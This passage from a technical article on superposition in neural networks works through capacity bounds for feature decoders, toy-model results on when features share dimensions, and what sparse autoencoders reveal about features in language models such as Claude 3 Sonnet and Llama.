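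d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

The proof uses the same kind of tail bound as for a single pair of random vectors. The cross-talk on one feature exceeds ε with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)), and a union bound over the n features multiplies this by n. The required dimension d stays linear in k because the union bound has to cover only the features, not every set of k features.

With 4,096 dimensions, a million features, ε = 1/2 and a failure probability of 1 percent, the formula guarantees k = 26. The normal approximation gives 32 for the same failure probability. In simulations with up to 24 active features and 40,000 trials per setting, Vompa found that this approximation came closer to the observed failure rate as failures became rarer.

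The guarantee assumes that the directions are random and that the active features are chosen independently of them. Training can break this assumption, as it did for "December" and "Christmas", so the guarantee may not hold for a trained network.

### One linear map for every input

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng showed in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the k² in the guarantee for every set does not result from relying on coherence or from reading each feature along its own direction. In their setup, the network stores each feature i along a representation vector aᵢ, and a later layer reads it with a probe vector bᵢ. They require bᵢ · h to be within ε of fᵢ for every feature, on every input with at most k nonzero features whose values lie between −1 and 1.

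For a fixed ε, O(k² log n) dimensions suffice. To show this, let the probes equal the representation vectors and choose random directions with a coherence below ε/k, so that the total cross-talk stays below ε. They also proved that any choice of vectors needs

d = Ω((k²/log k) log(n/k))

where Ω means at least a constant times the expression that follows. This lower bound applies when n is large enough compared with k.

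To prove the lower bound, suppose d is below it, and arrange the dot products bᵢ · aⱼ in an n-by-n table. The table's rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries are all close to 1. By Alon's result on such tables, a rank this low means that at least one off-diagonal entry exceeds ε/k in absolute value. The same is true of the smaller table for any n/(4k + 1) of the features, so every group of that size contains a pair in which one feature's probe picks up more than ε/k from the other.

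Each such pair can be represented by a line in a graph whose points are the features. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in a graph where every group of a certain number of points contains at least one line. Here it implies that some probe picks up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign. An input that activates only k features with same-sign contributions moves the probe's readout by more than k × ε/k = ε, although the correct value is zero.

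The proof has to consider probes and representation vectors together because bounds on the angles between representation vectors are not enough. A probe must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but those vectors need not be nearly perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case from nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₙ, u and v. With one choice of their constants, feature i has the representation vector aᵢ = cᵢ + 3u and the probe bᵢ = cᵢ + 3v. The dot product bᵢ · aᵢ is then about 1, and bᵢ · aⱼ is about 0 for every other feature j. Yet any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probes, while each feature's representation vector has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own probe.

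This arrangement needs long vectors and magnifies any remaining overlap among the original vectors by a factor of up to 16. If the probes and representation vectors all have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each probe must point in nearly the same direction as its representation vector, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular. So we can tell how much features interfere from the angles between their stored directions only if we also know how later layers read them.

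### Adding a bias and a ReLU

A network layer can follow a linear readout with a bias and a ReLU. Garg and colleagues proved that this reduces the required number of dimensions by at most a constant factor if the decoder has to detect every feature for every set of k features. If a feature's readout is higher on an input that lacks the feature than on one that contains it, a bias and a ReLU cannot reverse that order, so no threshold can classify both inputs correctly.

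On average, however, the nonlinear step greatly improves accuracy. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the squared error of linear decoders for uncorrelated features with equal variance. It implies that the average R² is at most d/n, however rare the features are. This limit is one half for two opposite features in one dimension, matching the value found earlier, and 0.004 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. With the same million features and an average of about 45 active, a decoder that outputs 1 above one half and 0 below it makes about one error per input, giving an R² of about 0.98. The linear decoder does badly because small errors on nearly a million inactive features add up to far more than the signal from the active ones. The threshold removes almost all of these errors.

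Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied the decoder ReLU(WᵀWx + b) for features that are either 0 or 1. The vector x contains the feature values, the columns of W are the feature directions, and b contains a bias for each feature. The decoder succeeds if its output is positive for exactly the active features.

They first let each feature be active independently with probability k/n. If the directions form a tight frame with a coherence well below 1/log n, the decoder succeeds with high probability as long as k is well below d/log n. Their bias sets a threshold of one half and subtracts the average cross-talk on each feature. The constants in the proof are conservative. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the proof guarantees 99 percent reliability only up to an average of 16 active features, even if the directions reach the Welch bound.

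They found an exact condition for the worst case. An inactive feature's readout is highest when the k features that overlap with it most positively are active, and an active feature's readout is lowest when it occurs with the k − 1 features that overlap with it most negatively. A suitable bias exists if and only if, for every feature, its highest readout when inactive is below its lowest readout when active.

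An example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, shows how much the average and worst cases can differ. The directions form an equiangular tight frame in which every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, the readout is at most 3/7 for an inactive feature and at least 5/7 for an active one. With four, both limits are 4/7, so correct decoding is no longer guaranteed. Even so, the paper shows a pattern of six active features that the decoder recovers without error. In general, the largest number of active features k for which such a frame decodes every pattern correctly is close to 1/(2μ), or about √d/2 when n is much larger than d.

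This is consistent with the extra logarithm in the bound for linear maps. An equiangular tight frame with real coordinates has at most d(d + 1)/2 directions, and at that size log(n/k) and log k are within a constant factor of each other. They cancel in the lower bound, which leaves d proportional to k².

### Sparse optimization

A decoder that considers all the features jointly can avoid the k² growth in dimensions even in the worst case. Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse list of numbers (here, the feature values) from a smaller number of linear measurements (here, the d coordinates of h). The decoder, basis pursuit, picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce h. For suitable directions, including random ones, O(k log(n/k)) dimensions are enough to recover every list with at most k nonzero values exactly.

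The proof uses restricted isometry, the property that W approximately preserves the length of every list with at most 2k nonzero values. The number is 2k because two lists with k nonzero values each can differ in up to 2k places. If two different lists produced the same h, W would map their difference to zero, violating the property. The three directions at 120 degrees fail once k reaches 2 if values can be negative, because activating features 1 and 2 with a value of 1 each gives the same vector as activating feature 3 with a value of −1.

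The probability that a random W fails on a given group of 2k features falls exponentially in d. The logarithm of the number of such groups is only of order k log(n/k), so by a union bound, a d proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to make W unlikely to fail on any of them.

A joint decoder can recover features that a single threshold misses, as the example with 100 active features shows. A threshold of 0.7 selects about 101 candidates, of which 97 are correct and four are false alarms. The decoder then finds the values for these candidates that best reproduce h, which are close to 1 for the correct ones and close to 0 for the false ones. It subtracts their contributions from h. What remains comes mainly from the three missed features, so the typical cross-talk is only about √(3/4,096), or 0.03. The missed features have readouts close to 1, well above this cross-talk, so a second pass finds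 them.

| Decoder | Inputs covered | Dimensions, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Every input with k active features | Between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n |
| Linear map with a threshold, or a bias and a ReLU | Every set of k active features | Between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n |
| Linear map with a threshold, or a bias and a ReLU | Almost every set, for random directions | k log n |
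| Sparse optimization | Every input with k active features | k log(n/k) |

These guarantees require the decoder to have the feature directions. For a trained network, researchers have to estimate those directions, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. Standard sparse autoencoders select the active directions in one step, using a linear readout and a threshold. Vompa compared them with versions that repeatedly correct the selection.

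A single step gave an R² of 0.70 on hidden vectors from CLIP, an image model. A method that picks one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution reached 0.76. For the language model Qwen3-4B, every method gave an R² of about 0.999, so Vompa also replaced the model's hidden vectors with the reconstructions and measured how much worse its predictions became. The loss rose by 0.100 with a single step and by 0.041 with the one-at-a-time method. A method that adjusts all the selected directions together did worse with more steps, raising the loss by 0.132 after 16. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very strong activations in the language model, which a decoder can remove before it looks for weaker ones. Whether language models themselves decode features in several steps is still speculative.

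### Precision sets a different limit

None of these bounds limits how much information a vector can contain. With unlimited precision, a single number h could record any set of features. If feature 1 adds 1 to h, feature 2 adds 2, feature 3 adds 4, and so on, the binary digits of h show exactly which features are active. But a million features would need a million binary digits, and a small amount of noise would corrupt most of them.

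Shi and colleagues give the corresponding limit for finite precision. If each coordinate lies between −R and R, and a decoder can only distinguish values at least δ apart, a vector with d coordinates can represent at most (1 + 2R/δ)^d different messages. With 256 distinguishable values per coordinate, 4,096 coordinates can carry 32,768 bits. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes only about 1,470 bits. The vector therefore has ample room for this information, and the 690 false alarms at k = 100 come from how the decoder reads it.

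Reading sums of random vectors doesn't require high precision. If the vectors have coordinates of +1 and −1, the coordinates of a sum of k vectors are typically about √k in size. Thomas and colleagues note that clipping these coordinates at a constant multiple of √k causes a negligible loss of accuracy.

Plate used a similar count to explain how a vector of 512 numbers can hold three pairs of vectors of the same length. If the vectors come from a known list of 1,024 items, identifying six of them takes at most 60 bits. The sum contains enough information to identify the six items, but too little to reconstruct six arbitrary vectors.

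## When training makes features share dimensions

The decoder guarantees assume that someone has already chosen the feature directions. A network has to learn its directions in training, and it can also save space by ignoring some features. Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to show when training makes features share dimensions and when it makes the network ignore some of them. Most later theory starts from their model.

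### The toy model

The network receives n feature values, compresses them into d numbers and tries to rebuild the original list. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. An active feature has a random value between 0 and 1, and an inactive one has the value 0. The network computes

h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

This is the decoder that Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied, with the feature directions as the columns of W and the biases in b. The second line uses the same matrix, transposed, so the network reads each feature along the direction that stores it (a tied readout). A positive bias lets the network output the average value of a feature that it doesn't store, and a negative bias removes small amounts of interference. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average of

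I₁(f₁ − f′₁)² + I₂(f₂ − f′₂)² + … + Iₙ(fₙ − f′ₙ)²

The experimenter sets the importance Iᵢ of each feature to imitate real tasks, where some features help more than others. The vectors wᵢ can have any length, and if training shrinks a feature's vector to zero, the network does not store that feature.

How the network stores five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions depends on their sparsity. When the features are dense, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the other three. At p = 0.2 it stores four features as two opposite pairs and ignores the fifth. At p = 0.1 it stores all five as a pentagon. An otherwise identical network without the ReLU stores only the d most important features, however sparse they are.

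### Benefit and interference

For the network without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to write the loss, up to scale, as

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the interference, and it grows as their directions overlap. Suppose two features of importance 1 share one dimension, with w₁ = a and w₂ = c. The loss is then

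(1 − a²)² + (1 − c²)² + 2a²c² = 1 + (1 − a² − c²)²

This is never below 1, which is the cost of storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other. Sharing the dimension therefore gains nothing.

The ReLU changes the second sum. As p approaches 0, inputs with two or more active features become so rare that the loss comes almost entirely from inputs with one. If only feature i is active, with a value of 1, the loss is

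Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)²

A negative overlap now adds no error, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap. This is why sparse features tend to end up with negative overlaps. If all the stored vectors have length 1 and the biases are zero, training amounts to spreading points over a sphere. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of finding how electrons that repel one another would arrange themselves on a sphere.

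### When two features share one dimension

For two features that are each 0 or 1, dropping one costs p and storing both in opposite directions costs 2p², as calculated earlier. Sharing is therefore better if p is below 1/2. Now suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has a lower importance, I. Dropping the second costs Ip. Sharing costs (1 + I)p², because the network loses both features whenever they occur together. Sharing is better only if

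p < I/(1 + I)

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, p must be below 1/11 for them to share the dimension. The less important the second feature is, the rarer it has to be.

The exact threshold depends on the distribution of feature values. In the toy model's data, active features have values between 0 and 1, and two opposite features that occur together cancel only partly. Dropping a feature then gives a loss of p/3 and sharing gives p²/3, so sharing is better at every p below 1. If the network instead uses a bias to output the dropped feature's average, the loss from dropping falls to p/3 − p²/4, and sharing is better only below p = 4/7.

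Elhage and colleagues tested this trade by training ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance, then discarding the worst network and averaging the other nine. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The networks either ignored the second feature, made it share the dimension with the first, or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The boundaries are sharp because, in the researchers' formulas, each candidate solution has its own loss curve, and the best solution changes abruptly where two curves cross. They call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

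Those formulas cover only three candidate solutions. Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath, in a comment published with the paper, found a fourth by calculating the exact loss for a network without biases. When both features are important and usually active, their weights can settle near w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2. The network then outputs the average of the two values for both features. If both are always active, this gives an expected error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one of them. A bias would remove the advantage, because the network could then drop one feature and always guess 1/2 for it, which also gives an expected error of 1/12.

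### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To study larger numbers of features, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The number of stored features rose unevenly as the features became sparser. Over a wide range of sparsity levels, the networks stored about two features per dimension, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At other levels, the features formed several other shapes.

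| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network usually contains many of these shapes, each in a subspace perpendicular to the others. Each feature therefore interferes with only a few others in its own shape, so interference from several features is less likely to add up.

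The shapes deform when the features differ. In a pentagon with p = 0.05, making one feature more frequent pushes the other four away from it. If it becomes rarer, the other four move closer to it, until the pentagon suddenly collapses into two opposite pairs and the network no longer represents the rare feature. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a positive overlap, which the ReLU alone does not remove. The trained networks therefore use a slightly negative bias, and their vectors are somewhat longer than 1 to make up for the signal that the bias removes.

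Elhage and colleagues described some of this geometry as "too elegant to be true" and suspected that part of it was specific to their model. The fractions in the table are more general because they follow from a limit on how any set of vectors can divide up d dimensions.

### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

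Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i. Capacity is 1 if the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and it falls towards 0 as overlaps increase. An ignored feature has a capacity of 0. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity feature dimensionality. The last column of the table above gives its value for each shape. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, capacity is also the squared correlation between a feature and its tied linear readout.

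The capacities of all n features add up to at most d. The proof uses the Gram matrix G, whose row i lists the dot products of wᵢ with all the feature vectors:

1. The numerator of Cᵢ is the square of the i-th entry in row i, and the denominator is the row's squared length. So Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between row i and the i-th coordinate axis.
2. G has rank at most d, so all its rows lie in a subspace of some dimension r ≤ d. No vector in that subspace is closer in angle to the i-th axis than the axis's own projection onto the subspace. Cᵢ is therefore at most the squared length of that projection.
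3. The squared lengths of the projections of all n axes onto an r-dimensional subspace add up to exactly r. The capacities therefore add up to at most r, and so to at most d.

Scherlis and colleagues also proved that the total reaches d only when the features fall into mutually perpendicular blocks and the vectors in each block form a tight frame. The pairs and triangles in the toy model are small blocks of this kind.

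Training can be treated as dividing a limited total capacity among features to minimize the loss. At the optimum, moving a little capacity from one feature to another cannot lower the loss. A small increase in capacity therefore reduces the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature with a capacity between 0 and 1. The rate is at least λ for features that already have a full dimension and at most λ for ignored ones. If each added amount of capacity reduces the loss less than the one before, features can settle at a fraction of a dimension. If it reduces the loss more, each feature gets either a full dimension or none. This argument assumes only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that the network can realize every allocation within the total.

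### The fourth-moment condition

Scherlis and colleagues worked out the allocation exactly for a network with a different task, computing a weighted sum of squares, v₁f₁² + … + vₙfₙ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each of d neurons squares a linear combination of the features, and the network sums the results and adds a bias. A neuron that mixes f₁ and f₂ also produces the product f₁f₂, which is not in the target sum.

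With the best bias, the expected squared error is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where κ is the average of fᵢ⁴. For features with this mean and variance, κ is the kurtosis, which is high for distributions that are usually near zero but occasionally take large values. The first term is the error in the squares, and the second comes from the unwanted products. A higher kurtosis makes the first term more important, so the network gains more by representing additional features despite the interference.

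Two features of importance 1 and a single neuron are enough to find the threshold for sharing. Dropping one feature gives a loss of κ − 1. If both features share the neuron with equal weight, the loss is smallest at ‖w₁‖² = ‖w₂‖² = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where it equals 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Sharing therefore gives a lower loss exactly when κ is above 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. At κ = 9, for example, the loss is 8 with dropping and 3.2 with sharing.

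Sparsity raises the kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, its kurtosis κ is 9/(5p), which is above 3 when p is below 0.6. With many features, those with an importance between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ share dimensions. At p = 0.2, κ is 9 and this range runs from λ/4 to λ. More important features each get a full dimension, and the network doesn't represent less important ones. If κ is 3 or less, the d most important features each get a full dimension and the network doesn't represent the rest.

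The quadratic network puts all the features that share dimensions in one large block, while the toy model usually forms many small blocks. Block size matters to anyone studying the neurons because, with small blocks, some rotation of the coordinates leaves each neuron representing only a few features, whereas with one large block the neurons mix many features under any rotation.

### Correlated features

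In real data, many features occur together. Elhage and colleagues imitated this by making certain features always active on the same inputs, with unrelated values. Their networks tended to store such features at right angles. When there wasn't enough room, they placed the features close together, and with even less room, they stored only their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, which let the ReLU remove the interference.

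Prieto and colleagues point out that this setup understates how much correlated features can help each other, because the features' values remained unrelated. In the simplest opposite case, two features always have the same value, f. If both have the vector 1/√2 in one dimension, then h = √2 f, and each readout is h/√2 = f, which is exact without a ReLU. Half of each readout comes from the feature itself and half from interference by the other feature.

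The same applies whenever the n feature values vary within a subspace of at most d dimensions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, then gives a linear readout with no error. Real data lie only near such a subspace, so some harmful interference remains for a bias and a ReLU to remove.

Constructive interference also needs smaller weights. To store n features separately and filter out the interference, a network needs a vector of length about 1 for each feature, so the squared lengths add up to about n. If the network instead projects the features onto d principal components, the squared lengths add up to d. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection, especially when d is much smaller than n.

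Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the features' directions followed the cycle. With six to ten dimensions, the network with a ReLU switched to arranging the features in pairs with opposite directions, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. In their network for 10,000 words from Wikipedia, related words formed clear clusters at a width of 200. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800, but adding weight decay made them clear again.

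At a width of 1,000, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and principal component analysis of the raw data on month words gave a circle too. The network only had to rebuild lists of words, not calculate with dates, so a circle of months in a network isn't by itself evidence that the network uses it for calendar arithmetic.

### Structural and incidental overlap

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. Interference is incidental if unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, as with marine biology and abstract algebra, and structural if the overlap reflects a relationship between the features, such as the order of the days of the week. A researcher would want to undo incidental sharing, but doing the same to structural sharing could discard information.

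In one example, five features share three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. Each feature in the triangle has a capacity of 2/3 and each feature in the opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2, which add up to 3. A method that returns five separate directions does not record which features belong to the same group.

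Ivanov and colleagues recover the groups from the d-by-d matrix WWᵀ, which doesn't depend on the order in which the features are listed. In this example, the matrix multiplies vectors in the plane by 3/2 and vectors along the axis by 2. They prove that if a toy network uses its full capacity, each feature lies in a subspace where the matrix multiplies every vector by the same number. The feature's capacity is its squared length divided by that number.

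The geometry alone does not show why features share a subspace. In the toy model, three unrelated sparse features form the same triangle as rock, paper and scissors do here. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to know which features occur together or how later layers use the arrangement.

### The critical width

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (September 2026), Guo, Liu and Gore studied the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished the groups. The vectors in one group had similar lengths, and those in the other had lengths near zero. The networks still represented more features than they had dimensions. As the width increased, the first group grew until, at a critical width, it included every feature.

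To estimate the critical width, compare the cost of ignoring one feature with the cost of storing it. If k features are active on average, ignoring a feature costs its average squared value, which is proportional to k/n and does not depend on d. When all features share the space and d is large enough, interference makes the cost of storing a feature roughly proportional to

(k²/(nd)) log(n/k)

The two losses are comparable when d is around k log(n/k). With natural logarithms, this is about 265 dimensions for 50 active features out of 10,000, but the formula holds only up to a constant factor. The same expression gives the number of dimensions that sparse optimization needs to recover k active features. The toy network, however, has only a single ReLU readout and is trained for low average error, not exact recovery on every input.

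Far below the critical width, most of the loss comes from ignored features, so the loss is proportional to k and falls slowly as the network gets wider. Far above it, doubling the width roughly halves the loss, and doubling k nearly quadruples it. If some features are active more often than others, the network represents the most frequent ones first. This raises the critical width but lowers the loss, because the ignored features are rare.

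The transition is continuous, unlike the sudden changes in the smallest toy models. A single feature's vector can jump from zero to nearly full length, but the fraction of 10,000 features that the network represents can still rise gradually.

### Independence, squared error and activation

The comparison between p and 2p² depends on how often the two features occur together. If two features with values of 0 or 1 are both active with probability q, sharing a dimension gives an expected loss of 2q. This is lower than the loss from dropping one when the second feature is active on fewer than half of the inputs that contain the first. Features that never occur together can share a dimension without adding to the loss, even if both are common.

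Training minimizes the average error, so errors that occur on few inputs add little to the loss. If it instead minimized the largest error on any input, storing two features in opposite directions would do no better than dropping one of them, because both options have a largest error of 1, however sparse the features are.

| Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Capacities add up to at most d | None about the data, loss or activation |
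| Linear networks gain nothing by sharing | Independent features, squared error |
| Two features share a dimension if p < 1/2 | Independent features with values of 0 or 1, squared error, ReLU, dropped feature read as 0 |
| Sharing requires a kurtosis above 3 | Independent features with a mean of 0, squared error, quadratic neurons |
| Critical width of order k log(n/k) | Independent features of equal importance and frequency, squared error, ReLU with bias |

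The broader pattern held when Scherlis and colleagues replaced the squares in their task and network with ReLU or GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Each feature still got a full dimension or none at mild sparsity, and features shared dimensions at high sparsity.

### Mixed neurons with room to spare

A neuron can come to represent several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity and traces it to random initial weights, which can make features overlap by chance. Training can then strengthen the overlap. The paper shows that regularization (a penalty added to the loss) or noise in the neurons can lead to this kind of polysemanticity.

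*Incidental polysemanticity*, an online report on this work, describes the mechanism in a variant of the toy model with no biases and at least as many neurons as features. Each input has exactly one active feature, and the loss includes a penalty on the sum of the absolute hidden activations. The penalty pushes all of a feature's weights towards zero with the same force, while the reward for representing the feature strengthens large weights more than small ones. Eventually each feature remains connected to only one neuron, usually the one it was most strongly connected to at the start.

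Any two of the n features have the same strongest neuron, out of d neurons, with probability 1/d. If their weights on it have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one weight shrinks. Half the time the signs are opposite, so the ReLU removes the interference and both features can keep using the neuron. Since there are about n²/2 pairs of features, about n²/(4d) neurons should serve two features. For 256 features, that is 64 of 256 neurons, or four of 4,096. Experiments across this range of widths agreed well with the formula.

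The two features in a pair formed this way have opposite directions and can still be recovered, so they meet both conditions for superposition even though n does not exceed d. Finding neurons that respond to several features therefore does not show that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

One reader objected that the result depends on never activating two features at once, and predicted that most of the mixed neurons would disappear if features often occurred together. One of the researchers agreed that this assumption matters, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together.

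Adding neurons is an inefficient fix because 256 features would need more than 16,384 neurons before the expected number of mixed neurons fell below one. The report instead suggests duplicating a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing to train, in the hope that each copy will specialize in one feature.

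## Do language models hold more features than dimensions?

Language models hold more tokens than dimensions, which anyone can confirm by counting an open model's vocabulary. They probably hold more features than dimensions too, but nobody has a list of features to count. Researchers have to infer the features from hidden vectors, and the number they find depends on the method they use.

### Overlaps between trained token embeddings

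*Representational Capacity* measured the cosines between token embeddings in dozens of open models and summarized each model by the mean plus two standard deviations. For random directions in d dimensions, this statistic equals 2/√d, twice the typical overlap.

| Model | Dimensions | Trained embeddings | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 | 0.044 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 |
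| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 0.282 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.999 | 0.036 |

The embeddings of the first five models are nearly perpendicular, but less so than random directions. Some of the extra overlap reflects spelling or meaning, as with the similar embeddings of "cat", "Cat" and "cats". The arithmetic on "king", "man" and "woman" works only roughly. "Queen" was among the 40 nearest tokens but did not come first, even after excluding all tokens containing "king" or "woman".

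The last two models belong to a separate group with values above 0.2, and nearly all models in that group use one matrix for both their input embeddings and their output vectors. *Representational Capacity* argues that embeddings with such high values cannot serve as distinguishable directions. But Gemma 7B is a working language model despite its extreme value. If all output vectors share a large component, it adds the same amount to every token's score and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between the vectors affect which token is chosen.

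The paper also compares the number of tokens in Llama 2 7B with the number of vectors given by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It uses 0.0645, the unrounded value in the table, as the model's tolerable overlap. For that overlap, the lemma gives 8.4 vectors, or 277 with a constant fitted to random vectors. Because the model has 32,000 tokens, the paper concludes that training packs vectors far more tightly than chance.

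This conclusion doesn't follow, because the lemma does not set a maximum number of vectors. Also, 0.0645 is not the largest overlap in the model. If the overlaps were normally distributed, about 12 million of the 512 million pairs would exceed it. Random vectors would pass the same test, because their value of 0.031 gives a supposed limit of fewer than four vectors, which any 32,000 of them would exceed.

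The paper then optimized sets of up to 32,000 vectors to reduce their largest overlap and fitted a new formula to the results. For Llama 2 7B, the formula gives an upper bound of about 40 million directions. This isn't a true upper bound either, because the Reed–Solomon construction with polynomials of degree at most 4 gives about 1.07 billion vectors in 4,096 dimensions with overlaps of at most 0.0625.

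Tokens are the easy case because each input position holds only one. It is harder to determine whether the features in a d-dimensional hidden vector are drawn from a set of more than d features.

### From word senses to sparse autoencoders

The idea that a learned vector is a sum of several meanings predates today's language models. Arora and colleagues (2016) argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that the embedding of an ambiguous word is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. They recovered those vectors with sparse coding, which learns a list of directions and approximates each vector in a collection as a sum of just a few of them.

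A sparse autoencoder does the same for hidden vectors. It has many more units, called latents, than the hidden vector has dimensions, and it works in two steps:

1. The encoder computes the activation of each latent from the hidden vector: aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ).
2. The decoder rebuilds the hidden vector as a sum of learned directions: ĥ = c + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁‖w₁‖ + a₂‖w₂‖ + …)

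The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The second term multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making activations tiny and directions very long. Researchers then read the texts that activate a latent most strongly and try to name what they have in common.

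In 2023, researchers used this method on small language models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained dictionaries of three sizes and checked which latents never activated over ten million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Silent | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
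| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the hidden vectors. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another to discussions of brain science. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. This generalization would be surprising if the latents only summarized the training text.

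Anthropic did not publish the model's width. Even if it were 16,384, the width of Llama 3.1 405B, the smallest dictionary would have 64 latents per dimension.

### What the size of a dictionary counts

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training, so the size is not evidence about the model. The number of latents that remain active is better evidence, but it also depends on this choice. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest dictionary had more than ten times as many active latents as the smallest.

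An autoencoder can also find more latents than there are features. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two features, each 0 or 1, stored along perpendicular axes, so that h = (f₁, f₂). Two latents are enough for perfect reconstruction, and when both features are active the sparsity term costs 2λ. Now add a third latent along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), and let the three activations be

a₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), a₂ = ReLU(h₂ − h₁), a₃ = 1.41 × ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

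Reconstruction is still perfect. But when both features are active, only the third latent activates, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Three latents therefore give a lower training loss than two, although the layer has no superposition.

A dictionary can also miss features. Up to 35 percent of the variance in Claude's hidden vectors remained unexplained. Templeton and colleagues call their list of features incomplete, and they found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries to get their own latents.

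The answer depends partly on what counts as a feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* defines a feature's value as a function of the input text alone, so features exist whether or not any model represents them. Under this broad definition, two numbers stored in perpendicular directions already provide unlimited readable features, because a linear readout can return any weighted combination of them, such as their sum or difference.

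A convincing count would need more than d features that vary separately. Shi and colleagues propose dividing the number of features that a decoder can recover, all to the same tolerance, by the number of dimensions. The result cannot exceed 1 if the directions are all perpendicular. Their limit of d/n on the average R² of a linear decoder can be used to rule out redundant lists. If someone labelled 10,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance in text, and a non-linear decoder recovered them all from 1,000 dimensions with an R² of 0.9, that would nearly settle the question. Toy models come with labelled features, but someone would have to produce the labels for a language model.

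### Autoencoders that stay close to random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual scores distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. They first built artificial hidden vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active in each vector. They then gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

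When all features were equally common, TopK, a type of sparse autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of latents on each input, recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. The other three types explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one found only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

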